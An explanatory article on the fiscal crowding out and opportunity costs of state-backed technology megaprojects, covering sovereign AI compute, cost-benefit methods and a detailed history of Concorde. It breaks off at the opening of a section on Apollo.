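# Fiscal Crowding Out and Opportunity Costs of State-Backed AI and Technology Megaprojects

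## What crowding out and opportunity cost mean, and how they are measured

Since the 1950s, governments have put large sums into single technology programmes, including a supersonic airliner, the Moon landings, Soviet computerised planning and, in the 2020s, public computing centres for artificial intelligence. Critics have argued that the money, engineers and materials would have been better used elsewhere. This criticism combines two separate claims, one about opportunity cost and one about crowding out. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people or materials. Crowding out is a fall in other public or private spending that the programme causes. Either can be large while the other is small.

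The complaint is mostly about megaprojects, which are single programmes large enough to compete visibly with other claims on a budget or a skilled workforce. A recent target is sovereign compute, AI computing capacity that a government funds or secures so that it has domestic control or assured access. Some of this support takes the form of tax exemptions. A government that exempts data centres from a tax gives up revenue, and this tax expenditure has the same effect on the budget as direct spending. Sweden used an electricity tax exemption to attract data centres, and *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* (Johansson and Kriström, 2025) puts the lost revenue in the order of €100 million.

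### Cost without displacement, and the reverse

Switzerland's Apertus, an openly released language model built by two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre, shows how a public project can have a cost that does not appear in the accounts. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) reports that training the model took more than 10 million hours of graphics-processor time on public machines. Once a government has bought such machines, running a model on them need not reduce any other budget. But those hours could have been used for other work, such as climate modelling or drug research, and the best of those alternatives is the opportunity cost. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, says that officials must ignore sunk costs, which have already been incurred and which no decision can change,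 but should still count what the resources already paid for could do or sell for elsewhere.

The best alternative may also be something nobody proposed, such as a vaccination campaign that no ministry drafted, and its loss would not appear in any budget. To estimate opportunity cost, an analyst therefore has to construct the alternative and put a value on it, as the economist David Henderson did for Concorde.

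Conversely, displacement can be total while the opportunity cost is close to zero. In an invented example, a defence ministry shuts an obsolete missile line and moves its engineers and test ranges, which have no other employer or buyer, to a new missile. The accounts show the old line's budget falling to zero, but the country has given up only some missiles it no longer needed.

### Four channels of displacement

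When a finance ministry fixes a department's total budget for the next few years, a large new programme or a rise in the cost of an existing one forces the department to cut other spending or reject new requests. Economists can call this budget displacement, meaning crowding out inside government. In Britain, HM Treasury tells officials appraising proposals that most draw on departmental budgets fixed in advance. Cuts are usually documented, but new spending that is ruled out often isn't, because officials who know the ceiling may never request it.

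Borrowing spreads the loss more widely. The government sells bonds to pay for the programme, so no ministry has to lose funding that year. But some of the savers who buy the bonds would otherwise have lent to companies. With less to borrow, companies face higher interest rates and drop investments that no longer earn enough. Company investment is not displaced to the extent that bond buyers postpone their own consumption or bring in money from abroad, or when the economy has idle workers and idle savings, as in a deep recession. Taxpayers service the debt for years afterwards. A single programme can displace private investment through the bond market without anyone being able to detect it, because most government proposals, as HM Treasury observes, are too small to have a perceptible effect on the British economy.

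Crowding out can happen in a third way when the supply of skilled people or materials grows slowly. Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a physicist. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 1,000 researchers in some field, each paid £100,000. State laboratories and private firms employ 500 each, and each group spends £50 million on their pay. The government then adds £25 million to the state laboratories' budget, expecting them to hire 250 more people. If there are no new researchers to hire, the laboratories can only bid for those already employed. Total spending rises to £125 million for the same 1,000 researchers, so pay rises to £125,000 each. At that salary, the state laboratories can employ 600 researchers with their £75 million, while the firms, whose budgets have not changed, can employ 400.

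The state laboratories have grown by a fifth, but the country is doing no more research than before. It has moved 100 people from private projects to public ones and raised everybody's pay in the field by 25%. The raise is a transfer from taxpayers to researchers and uses up no resources. The real loss is whatever those 100 people would have produced at the firms. If higher pay draws more students into the field, the country will be able to do more research after some years, but a programme with a short schedule will have spent much of its money by then.

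Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this pattern in American wage data. Federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of how well research funding works may therefore be 30 to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. Firms that received no federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so public funding directly crowded out some of their inventive work. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that governments subsidise the demand for scientists without asking whether the supply can respond. The same logic applies to physical resources. Christoph writes that power, water and land with planning permission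 increasingly determine where anyone can build a data centre, and a public facility that takes a scarce grid connection leaves a private one waiting.

Crowding out through the last channel does not require a shortage. Suppose a company plans to spend £10 million on a project, then learns that a ministry will pay for it. The company accepts, and puts its own £10 million into something unrelated or returns it to shareholders. The project goes ahead as it would have anyway, so its additionality, the share of the supported activity that would not have happened without public money, is zero. If the company would have done only £6 million of the work by itself, additionality would be 40%.

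Public money can also have the opposite effect, called crowding in, where a programme causes other spending to rise, usually private research or investment. For example, a state laboratory may solve a basic problem that had made a product too risky to develop, and firms then hire their own researchers to develop it. Economists cannot tell from theory which effect will be larger, so they have to estimate it, as they have for American defence research.

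In the foreword to Myddelton's *They Meant Well* (2007), a study of six failed British state projects, Philip Booth argues that ministers often point to the jobs a programme creates but forget the jobs squeezed out by the cost of financing it and the research that other industries lose. The book comes from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, and Booth also asserts that private firms generally use resources better, which six failures cannot establish. His narrower point about jobs does not depend on free-market politics. HM Treasury gives the example of a state loan that keeps a business open, where the business takes up workers and premises that other, perhaps more productive, firms might have used. The Treasury also forbids officials to count the rounds of consumer spending that follow a public payment, since almost any public spending sets these off, whatever its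 merit.

### The test for a public project

To judge whether a programme is worth its cost, an economist adds up its benefits and costs year by year and gives less weight to later years. With a correction for the cost of taxation, the sum is:

$$NPV = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{B_t - \lambda C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

NPV is the net present value, the programme's worth in today's money. The letter t counts years from the start, and T is the last year with any cost or benefit. B<sub>t</sub> is the benefit to society in year t and C<sub>t</sub> is the cost to the taxpayer, both adjusted for inflation. The discount rate r sets how much less later amounts count. λ is the marginal cost of public funds, which is the cost to society of raising one more unit of tax revenue, including the loss of activity the tax discourages. A programme passes if its NPV is above zero. Costs to private parties are also included,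 but without λ, because they don't require tax revenue.

Governments disagree about the discount rate, r, and the disagreement is partly about crowding out. One approach bases the rate on how society weighs later benefits against earlier ones. Britain's old rate of 3.5% came from this approach. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) breaks that rate into 0.5% because people prefer to have things sooner, 2% because people in the future will probably be richer and value an extra pound less, and 1% for the chance of a catastrophe. The other approach, which HM Treasury used until 2003, bases the rate on the return the money could be expected to earn if left in the private sector. The discount rate then includes one kind of opportunity cost, lost private investment.

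The two approaches now give very different discount rates in Britain and the United States. Freeman and Groom recommended 3%, made up of 2% for time and 1% for risk, and the British government adopted 3% as its headline rate in the November 2026 Budget (University of York, 2026). In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) prescribes 7% for most federal programmes, which is intended to match the pretax return on private capital, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). The Biden administration replaced the circular in 2023, but *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version. A benefit of £100 that arrives in 30 years is worth £41 today at 3% and £13 at 7%, so the choice of rate can greatly change the estimated value of a research programme with a distant payoff.

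λ is the cost to society of raising one pound of public money. It is more than a pound because a tax on wages leads some people to work less, and the lost work is a cost on top of the tax itself. Johansson and Kriström recount that William Vickrey, who studied the New York subway's deficit in the 1950s, put the cost of covering it from city taxes at 130 cents per dollar. Bos, van der Pol and Romijn report in *Should CBA's include a correction for the marginal excess burden of taxation?* that the 1992 American circular adds 25% to public costs, which makes λ equal to 1.25. In appraisals of transport projects, Denmark adds 20% and Sweden 30%, while most European countries add nothing.

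Bos and colleagues think it is usually right to add no correction for tax distortion. A government could raise money with almost no distortion by charging every inhabitant the same fixed sum, but hardly any government does so because the poor would suffer most. Governments tax income instead, accepting that people will work less in exchange for a more equal society. If voters value the added equality about as much as the lost work, the gain offsets the loss and λ is 1. This assumption is convenient and hard to check, but economists also disagree about how large a correction should be. The Dutch finance minister accepted the case and kept the correction out of official guidance, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam.

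Britain leaves the correction out for a different reason. Ministers fix the total budget first, so no single proposal causes any extra tax, and the cost of raising funds cannot help officials choose between proposals. That reasoning is sound for a bypass but weaker for a megaproject, which may be large enough to increase the total budget. Johansson and Kriström note that λ can also fall below 1. A pollution tax, for instance, may do some good by discouraging pollution.

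A worked example shows how much these choices affect the result. A hypothetical computing centre costs £100 million in year 0 and yields benefits of £15 million a year for the next ten years. The table gives its net present value in millions of pounds.

| Discount rate | Cost of funds ignored (λ = 1) | Cost of funds included (λ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +50 | +25 |
| 3% | +28 | +3 |
| 7% | +5 | −20 |

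Whether the centre passes depends on the discount rate and the correction for the cost of taxation. With neither adjustment, its benefits exceed its costs by £50 million. Discounting at 7% reduces the present value of the ten years of benefits to £105 million, which is still more than the £100 million of spending. At λ = 1.25 without discounting, the spending costs society £125 million, and the centre still passes. Applying both American values together produces a net loss of £20 million, while the British values, 3% and no correction for tax, produce a net gain of £28 million. The American combination may be too harsh, because some economists build the cost of taxation into the discount rate instead, as Bos and colleagues mention, so raising both may count part of the same harm twice.

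A project with a positive result can still have an opportunity cost that exceeds its benefit. Suppose the same £100 million would produce a net £40 million, at the British values, if spent on a hospital scheme, also hypothetical. If only one can be funded, the computing centre's net £28 million is £12 million less than the hospital scheme would produce, even though the centre passes the test by itself. As Christoph frames the question, a finance ministry should therefore ask what the same money would produce in its next-best use, inside or outside the AI sector.

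Forecasts also tend to be too optimistic, so HM Treasury requires officials to raise estimated costs and lower estimated benefits. Officials must also work out how far a key assumption can worsen before the proposal stops being worthwhile. At British values, the centre stays worthwhile until annual benefits fall from £15 million to about £11.7 million. If its cost doubled, the result would be minus £72 million. Many of Myddelton's six projects overran in time and cost by more than 100%. He selected them because they went wrong, so they do not show how the average project performs, but they do show that an overrun of this size is possible.

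### Paying for a choice

Defenders of early spending on a new technology often say that a smaller payment now keeps open the choice to act later. Economists call the worth of such a payment its option value.

Suppose a full national programme would cost £100 million. There is a 30% chance that the technology works and the programme yields £200 million, and a 70% chance that it yields nothing. Building it immediately has an expected return of £60 million, which is an expected loss of £40 million. Now suppose the government first spends £10 million on a pilot that reveals whether the technology works, and builds the full programme only if it does. This gives a 30% chance of gaining £100 million, worth £30 million on average. Subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves an expected gain of £20 million, or slightly less with discounting. The pilot turns an expected loss into an expected gain because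 the government can stop before paying for a programme that would yield nothing.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of success. If that chance is 10% rather than 30%, the choice is worth £10 million, the same as the pilot costs, and in a new field nobody really knows which figure is right. HM Treasury recommends this kind of analysis for projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that guessed probabilities can make it look more accurate than it is. The result also assumes that the government will stop if the pilot fails. If it builds regardless, the gain of £20 million becomes an expected loss of £50 million. Myddelton relates that governments often continued with projects such as Concorde and the groundnut scheme, a failed plan to grow peanuts in colonial Tanganyika, after it had become clear that they were not commercially viable.

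Christoph accepts that a strict test would have rejected some investments that later paid off, and therefore treats some sovereign AI spending as an option. But because options cost money and expire, Christoph would have ministries make small, staged bets, each with a date for renewal or closure. In the invented pilot, if the government has to pay £10 million every year to keep the choice open, three years of waiting cost as much as the choice was worth.

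### Evidence that something was displaced

The best evidence of crowding out is a documented decision to cut one thing to pay for another, such as a cabinet minute or a budget law that moves a stated sum from one budget line to another. Such a document identifies the cause of the cut, which calculations alone cannot do. It can still mislead, because a minister who already wanted to close a laboratory may use a famous megaproject as an excuse. These documents also cover only cuts that required someone's signature.

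The next kind of evidence is a statistical estimate with a comparison group, which can detect losses too scattered for any document to record. Goolsbee's wage results allow such a comparison. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained from defence spending, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises. A general boom in engineering would have raised wages in both groups. But the estimate's reliability depends on how similar the groups otherwise are, and an airline boom in the same years would also have favoured aeronautical engineers. If some civil engineers move into defence work and their old employers have to pay more to replace them, wages in the comparison group rise too and the estimate comes out too low. Such an estimate is also an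 average over many programmes, so it makes displacement by any one of them more likely but does not prove it.

The most common comparison in political argument simply sets two sums side by side, as in the claim that a programme cost as much as forty hospitals. This is much weaker evidence than either of those measures, because it shows the programme's scale but not whether it caused other spending to fall. To show crowding out, a critic would have to establish that the hospitals were planned and lost their place to the programme, or that both drew on a single capped budget and the hospitals were next in line for funding. To show an opportunity cost, the critic doesn't need a cancelled hospital, but does have to show that the country could have built and staffed all forty, and then calculate their benefits with the same formula used for the programme's.

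## Concorde: what Britain spent and what it gave up

Britain and France jointly developed Concorde, an airliner that flew at about twice the speed of sound and carried passengers from 1976 until 2003. The manufacturers built sixteen production aircraft and sold nine, all to the two countries' state airlines.

The idea came from engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, who wanted to overtake the American companies that dominated the jet airliner market. In 1959 a committee of government and industry engineers, with nobody from the Treasury, suggested that the world might want between 150 and 500 supersonic airliners by 1970. Myddelton recounts that Aubrey Jones, the minister in charge, later admitted his department had not tried to estimate the market. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), which draws on British government archives, reports that the aircraft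 companies were reluctant at first because they doubted that such an aircraft could make money. Treasury officials doubted it too, and expected the cost to rise.

### A treaty with no way out

The United States declined to share the project, so Britain turned to France. On 29 November 1962 the two governments signed a treaty to split the development costs and work equally. The design study behind the agreement was about twenty pages long. The treaty had no ceiling on cost, no provision for review and no clause that let either country withdraw. Both finance ministries objected to the lack of a withdrawal clause, but Julian Amery, the British aviation minister, insisted on omitting it because he feared the French would otherwise pull out.

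Amery's worry was reasonable, because British ministers thought the country could not afford the aircraft alone, and a partner who was free to leave might leave Britain with the whole bill. But the omission meant that Britain, like France, gave up the choice to stop before they had a prototype, when nobody knew what Concorde would cost or whether any airline would buy it.

Britain tried to leave within two years. In October 1964 a new Labour government sent its aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, to tell the French that it was withdrawing. The government's lawyers advised that France would win a case at the International Court in The Hague and might receive £200 million in damages. Britain's half of the estimated £275 million development cost was then less than £140 million. On those figures it was cheaper to stay, and ministers gave in within a few months. Jenkins later thought that a confidential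 approach to the French could have ended the project without a lawsuit.

In 1969 the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" from a French lawsuit at fifty-fifty if Britain cancelled Concorde, according to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a British government history article. A year later his successor estimated the possible damages at between £40 million and £230 million, as Sakade found in the cabinet papers for *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*. Officials estimated that cancelling would save about £150 million. That was more than the expected damages of £115 million, assuming even odds and the largest award, but less than the £230 million Britain would owe if it were certain to lose and pay that award.

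Historians disagree about whether leaving the project would have been cheaper. Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than the damages would have. Johnman and Lynch, who studied 1961 to 1964, concluded the opposite. Both may be right for the periods they studied, since damages of £200 million were large compared with the cost estimates of 1964 but much smaller compared with those of the 1970s.

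The United States could cancel its own supersonic airliner programme without breaking a treaty. Congress voted in March 1971 to stop funding it, after taxpayers had spent more than $1 billion.

### What Concorde cost

In 1974 a minister gave Parliament the successive estimates of Concorde's development cost to Britain and France combined. Hansard (1974), the official record of debates, lists them in two columns, the first in the prices of the time and the second with inflation removed.

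| Date of estimate | As quoted (£ million) | At 1962 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |

The joint cost estimate for Concorde rose more than sixfold in cash terms and about three and a half times after inflation. Britain's share was originally estimated at between £75 million and £85 million. By January 1969, two months before the first prototype flew, the government had spent £155 million, according to Hansard (1969). The joint estimate reached £1,154 million in 1976 (Hansard, 1976) and then settled slightly lower.

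Myddelton attributes about a third of the increase after inflation to correcting the first estimates and about two thirds to extra development work. The aircraft had very little margin for error, because passengers and luggage made up only 6% of its take-off weight. A 1% increase in fuel meant eight fewer passengers out of a hundred. Engineers therefore kept redesigning it, and the production version was 20 feet longer than the prototype.

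Concorde's contracts weakened the manufacturers' incentive to control costs. Until 1968 the government paid their costs plus a profit. After that, a company's profit fell as its costs rose, but it could earn more by persuading officials to accept a change that improved performance. The partnership with France may have added as much as a third to costs, partly because each country wanted its own assembly line. Concorde's engine came from the TSR-2, a British bomber. When the government cancelled the bomber in 1965, all the remaining cost of developing the engine moved from the defence budget to the Concorde programme.

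By June 1980 the estimated cost of joint development was £1,134 million, or £567 million for each country, according to Hansard (1980). Building the aircraft also lost money. By the end of 1979 British manufacturers had spent £366 million on production and received £146 million from sales and leases. French manufacturers had spent 3,386 million francs and received 1,552 million, which left France with a production loss of about 1.8 billion francs.

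In the fullest official total for Britain, Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords on behalf of the government in April 1981 that Concorde had cost public funds £849 million in cash by the end of 1980, or £2,007 million at 1979 prices (Hansard, 1981). The first figure adds up the pounds as the government paid them, while the second converts each year's spending into 1979 prices before adding it up. The conversion more than doubles the total because most of the money was spent before or during the high inflation of the 1970s. Comparing £2,007 million with the original estimate of £75 million to £85 million therefore counts seventeen years of inflation as an overrun.

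The total covers development, production, support for aircraft in service and work in government laboratories, minus what the manufacturers earned from sales. It understates the public cost because it deducts the sale of Concordes to British Airways but leaves out the £160 million of public capital that the airline used to buy them, which the government wrote off in 1979. The government had also forgone about £20 million in dividends on that capital by March 1978, according to Hansard.

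In 1974, British Airways forecast operating losses of £110 million on the aircraft over ten years. When the government stopped paying for support in 1982, the airline took over that cost and bought the spare parts for £16.5 million. It later reported operating profits on Concorde. Those profits were calculated as fares minus the cost of running the aircraft, and excluded the development that taxpayers had paid for. To repay £2,007 million over 27 years of service, without interest, the British fleet would have had to earn about £74 million a year at 1979 prices.

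### Henderson's calculation

A government's total spending on a project does not measure what the country lost. In *Two British Errors* (1977), David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s, estimated the combined loss from Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), a British design of nuclear power station. His figure was £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, which Kelsey converts to about £33 billion in 2023 prices. C. B. Edwards of the University of East Anglia had done an earlier cost-benefit analysis, which an MP asked about in 1969 (Hansard, 1969), but Henderson's became the influential one.

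*Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, an essay on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, gives Henderson's upper estimate for the reactors as £2.1 billion. If the £4.4 billion combines his upper estimates, Concorde's share was about £2.3 billion.

Henderson's total of £2.3 billion is much more than the government spent. British retail prices rose by about two thirds between 1975 and 1979, so the official £2,007 million comes to roughly £1.2 billion at 1975 prices. The discount rate is the most likely reason for the gap. An economist who values a project partway through has to add to past spending the return that money could have earned elsewhere. Kelsey quotes Henderson's total without giving the discount rate, but the Treasury's standard rate for public investment was then 10%. At that rate, a pound spent in 1965 counts as £2.59 in 1975, compared with £1.34 at 3%, the headline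 rate that Britain adopted in November 2026. Much of the £2.3 billion is therefore probably forgone return, and a lower rate would reduce the total considerably.

Measuring the loss on Concorde also requires an alternative to compare it with. The simplest is not building it and letting its engineers and factories do other work. The true loss is smaller than the one in the accounts if those engineers and factories would have been idle, and larger if they would have built an airliner that sold well.

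Supporters of Concorde said the accounts missed its wider benefits, so Henderson put values on five wider effects. Myddelton reports that Henderson counted prestige and technical spin-offs as gains, and engine noise and the use of other countries' airspace as losses. He valued each of these four at between £10 million and £17 million, and they nearly cancelled out. The fifth, the effect on the balance of payments, was a loss of £28 million. The value of prestige is the easiest of these guesses to dispute, but it would have to be over a hundred times larger to cover a loss of £2.3 billion.

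Henderson also found that the £4.4 billion was twelve to thirteen times what all British universities spent on research and development in a year. That puts the universities' spending at around £350 million a year, and Concorde's share of the £4.4 billion at six or seven years of their research. No minister had offered the universities that money, so the comparison shows only the scale of the spending. In 1962, the state spent £151.6 million on all civil research, including £24 million for universities and learned societies. Even the first estimate for Concorde, which covered both countries, was about as large as that year's total.

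### The reactors, and the trouble with alternatives

Henderson compared the AGR with a specific alternative, American light water reactors, which Britain had considered in 1965. The state's Atomic Energy Authority, which had designed the AGR, assessed the bids for the first station, Dungeness B, with the state electricity company, and they found the AGR cheaper. Sir Alec Cairncross, the government's chief economist, suspected bias. Scientific advisers at the Ministry of Power could not check the claim because the electricity company refused to give them the figures. James Callaghan, the chancellor, told Treasury officials that a challenge might damage exports. Dungeness B opened in 1983 instead of 1970, at more than twice its planned cost after adjusting for inflation, and no foreign country bought an AGR.

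Soft Machines argues that Henderson was too confident about what American reactors would have cost. Britain eventually built one, Sizewell B, which came into service in 1995. Henderson's figures imply that it should have cost about £800 million at 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. If a fleet of American reactors had overrun by that much in the 1960s and 1970s, most of Henderson's estimated loss on the AGR might disappear. But Sizewell B is a poor guide to what a whole fleet would have cost twenty years earlier, because it was the only reactor of its kind in Britain, so its costs could not be spread over later stations, and construction started only after a three-year public inquiry.

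The AGRs also ran for much longer than critics in 1977 could have known. In 2019 they produced as much electricity as all Britain's wind turbines, a later benefit that Concorde did not match. But Kay argues in *Britain’s ‘great leap forward’ was start of nuclear power failure* that the country did not need the electricity when it ordered the stations. If so, the best alternative may have been fewer power stations of any kind, and a comparison with American reactors understates the loss.

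### The airliners Britain gave up

The documents on displacement concern two subsonic, wide-bodied airliners. Britain had been developing the first, the Airbus A300B, with other European countries. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was also building Concorde, had proposed the second, the BAC 3-11.

In March 1969 the Cabinet wanted to leave Airbus, partly to support the BAC 3-11. This made Concorde harder to cancel, because ministers feared that leaving two European projects would make Britain look unreliable. Concorde therefore did not displace Airbus.

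By June 1970, officials at the Ministry of Technology, which ran Concorde, were telling their minister that the aircraft was not an economic project. They listed immediate cancellation as one of two plausible options and argued that the workers and factories could move to industries that exported more. Officials at the Board of Trade, which was responsible for the state airlines, told their minister to press for cancellation. They thought the BAC 3-11 would do more for the aircraft industry than Concorde would.

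Hardly any of this reached the Cabinet. The Conservatives had just won an election, and Geoffrey Rippon, the new minister of technology, had been a junior aviation minister when Concorde began. He told his colleagues that it was too early to judge. Michael Noble, at the Board of Trade, wrote a paper that did not discuss whether to continue. Edward Heath, the prime minister, was unimpressed and asked for a review that weighed Concorde against the BAC 3-11, but the review he received covered only Concorde.

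On 1 December 1970 the Cabinet cancelled the BAC 3-11. Ministers accepted that it would be good for British aviation, but they gave it up partly because they could not afford it alongside Concorde. Few cases of budget displacement have better evidence, because this reason is on record, along with others.

We cannot know what the BAC 3-11 would have been worth, because it never flew. It might have become another loss, since it would have competed with the Airbus and with new American wide-bodied jets. Britain more certainly gave up other work that its engineers could have done. More than 24,000 people in Britain worked on Concorde in the early 1970s, and many had skills that another airliner project could have used.

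Airbus grew into one of the world's two largest makers of airliners, but its success is not a measure of what Britain gave up for Concorde. Britain left Airbus for other reasons and rejoined by the end of the 1970s through British Aerospace, the state company that had absorbed the British Aircraft Corporation. By leaving, Britain lost a founding partner's influence and some years of work. Strong sales also do not show how much the governments that stayed in earned. They lent money for new models and recovered it from later sales, so a fair estimate would subtract their loans and subsidies from the repayments and extra taxes, after discounting all of these amounts.

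In the 1980s the Treasury opposed new British loans for Airbus, but Margaret Thatcher overruled it. In *History Suggests Treasury Control is Sometimes for the Best*, Kelsey thinks she was probably right, although he sides with the Treasury on Concorde.

### The case for carrying on

Few ministers or officials expected Concorde to be a great commercial success. They argued mainly about how cancelling it would affect everything else.

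Jobs were the most visible concern. Tony Benn, the Labour minister who defended Concorde longest, represented Bristol, where the British aircraft were built. In 1969 he told the Cabinet that 16,000 people worked on the project, half of them in the city. Officials answered that skilled workers had quickly found other jobs after the TSR-2 was cancelled. In April 1974 an official group concluded that the aircraft industry already had plenty of work and that cancelling Concorde would have little effect on it. That conclusion applied to the country as a whole, and a fitter in Bristol might still have had to move or retrain.

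Others worried about the industry's skills. R. R. Duddy, a senior engineer on the government side, warned in 1970 that cancellation would reduce the Bristol factory to subcontract work for American companies. In early 1965, when the government was considering cancelling both Concorde and the TSR-2, Jenkins had said that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both. That argument was stronger then than after 1970. The Treasury replied that the industry was too large anyway.

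Supporters also expected Concorde to teach its suppliers new techniques. More than 700 British companies worked on it, and Myddelton accepts that many gained expertise. But in a 1971 study, the Centre for the Study of Industrial Innovation surveyed these firms and found that most were doing fairly ordinary work. It concluded that the evidence for spin-offs was too weak to justify large projects.

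Ministers cared most about Europe, because in 1962 Britain was applying to join the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, and wanted French support. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, vetoed the application about six weeks after the Concorde treaty. Ministers had the same reason to stay in the project when Britain applied again, although by 1970 Foreign Office officials thought that leaving would have little effect on the talks. If Britain really had needed Concorde to join, the gains from membership might have outweighed the project's entire loss.

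In November 1971 the Central Policy Review Staff, a small unit that Heath had created to advise the whole Cabinet, reported on Concorde. Lord Rothschild, the unit's head, began, "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." He still advised continuing, for political reasons. Britain was negotiating with Europe, and the government had just rescued Rolls-Royce, which made the British share of the engines.

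Airlines had taken out 74 options to buy Concorde by 1967, but Pan Am, the leading American carrier, dropped its options in January 1973, and others followed. Benn, who had criticised the earlier secrecy, published the figures in March 1974. He told Parliament that none of the development cost would be recovered and that the aircraft would sell for less than it cost to build. Selling more would not solve this, since Britain would lose £200 million to £225 million on the production of sixteen aircraft and still lose £120 million to £250 million on a hundred.

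His statement, in Hansard (1974), also set out the cost of each choice over the next four years. Stopping at once would cost £80 million in contract payments, redundancy and unemployment benefits. Finishing the sixteen aircraft would cost £205 million to £245 million, including British Airways' purchases. These figures rightly exclude the £405 million that Britain had already spent on development. Stopping was at least £125 million cheaper, before any damages to France.

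In the 1970s, a Treasury minister, Joel Barnett, told Parliament that over about ten years, finishing the aircraft would leave the balance of payments £30 million worse off than cancelling it would if no more were sold, and £10 million better off if five more were sold overseas. His estimate, recorded in Hansard, omits the opportunity cost, which is what the same workers and factories might have produced elsewhere.

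By May 1974 the Cabinet wanted to cancel Concorde if the French agreed. In June Harold Wilson, the prime minister, asked his French counterpart, Jacques Chirac, whether France would agree, and Chirac said no. France wanted three more aircraft. In July the two countries settled on the sixteen already under way, which gave Britain a limit on its commitment after almost twelve years. They recorded the limit in a new exchange of notes later that year.

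### Whether Whitehall learned

Henderson blamed the errors on state engineers having too much influence over advice to ministers, and on a British civil service that discouraged people from sharing doubts across departments or taking personal responsibility for advice. He also thought that by the late 1970s nobody had learned anything from either project.

Kelsey (2023), in *The Retreat from 'High Technology' in Post-War Britain*, agrees with much of the first part, although the archives show that by 1970 the problem was different, because officials were warning against Concorde and ministers kept the warnings from the Cabinet. He rejects the second part. In the mid-1960s the government had expected to build 150 Concordes, with factories able to produce three a month. In 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million for an improved version and a run of 100 aircraft, and officials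 from five parts of government advised against it. Michael Heseltine, the aerospace minister, wanted to scrap the project and described a run of only sixteen as a "masked cancellation". Kelsey therefore dates the retreat from such projects to the 1970s, before Thatcher came to power, and attributes it to economic arguments inside government.

The evidence that officials learned from Concorde is convincing, but the evidence that ministers did is weaker. Their decision to stop production shows little, because the airlines had already dropped their options and nobody wanted more aircraft. In 1977 the Central Policy Review Staff advised that any long-term nuclear programme should use American reactors, which it estimated would save £15 billion to £20 billion over twenty years. The Labour government instead ordered two more AGRs and would not commit itself to the American design. Henderson also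 asked whether anyone answered for the mistakes, and a smaller production run does not show whether anyone did.

Concorde is also part of a larger dispute over why Britain grew slowly after the war. By the 1960s the country was spending heavily on research but growing more slowly than its neighbours. In the 1980s the technology policy scholars Christopher Freeman and Keith Pavitt helped to popularise what Kelsey calls the misallocation thesis, which holds that defence and prestige projects such as Concorde had drawn research away from products that British firms could sell.

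Concorde's direct cost is too small to support that argument. In April 1974 a member of the House of Lords calculated that Britain had spent about £35 million a year on developing it since 1962, and defended the sum as acceptable for such an advance (Hansard, 1974). That was less than 0.1% of national income in 1970. For the argument to hold, the damage must have come through scarce engineers, whose absence reduced other industries' output by far more than their salaries. Kelsey says that a generation of scientists and engineers worked on dead ends, but he treats the argument as an attempt to explain away the puzzle of high research spending and low growth.

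Military research took up far more of the same people. The historian David Edgerton suggests that losses on defence research and procurement almost certainly exceeded those on Concorde and the reactors. *Industry's quick, quick, slow*, a Times Higher Education review of his work, objects that a weapon a government buys for its own use makes no commercial loss. It proposes comparing the weapon's cost with the price of a foreign one, and suggests Britain could have been richer if it had bought more weapons abroad.

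## Apollo and American defence research: did public money displace private research?

If military and prestige projects leave other industries short of engineers, the effect should be easiest to find in the United States during the Cold War. The federal government spent more than 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development in the mid-1960s, compared with 0.75% in recent years (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*). Most of the money went to the Department of Defense and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency created in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik.

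### What Apollo cost

President John F. Kennedy announced in May 1961 that the United States should land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from $744 million that year to $5.9 billion in 1966, and its share of federal spending from 0.9% to 4.4%, according to Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023). At its height the agency received more than 0.7% of US GDP, whereas Concorde's development cost Britain less than 0.1% of national income a year.

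The cost of Apollo is harder to establish. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, describes an undated agenda in NASA's archive for a meeting at which cost estimators hoped to agree on a total. According to the notes, nobody had come fully prepared and the data were "extremely sketchy". Dreier, who works for The Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, rebuilt the figures from NASA's budget submissions. He calculates that Apollo cost $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, and that the whole lunar effort, including robotic probes and the earlier Gemini flights, cost $28 billion. He puts spending up to the first landing in 1969 at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars.

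NASA also needed people. Its own staff and its contractors' employees together numbered about 41,000 in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965.

### What the critics thought the country gave up

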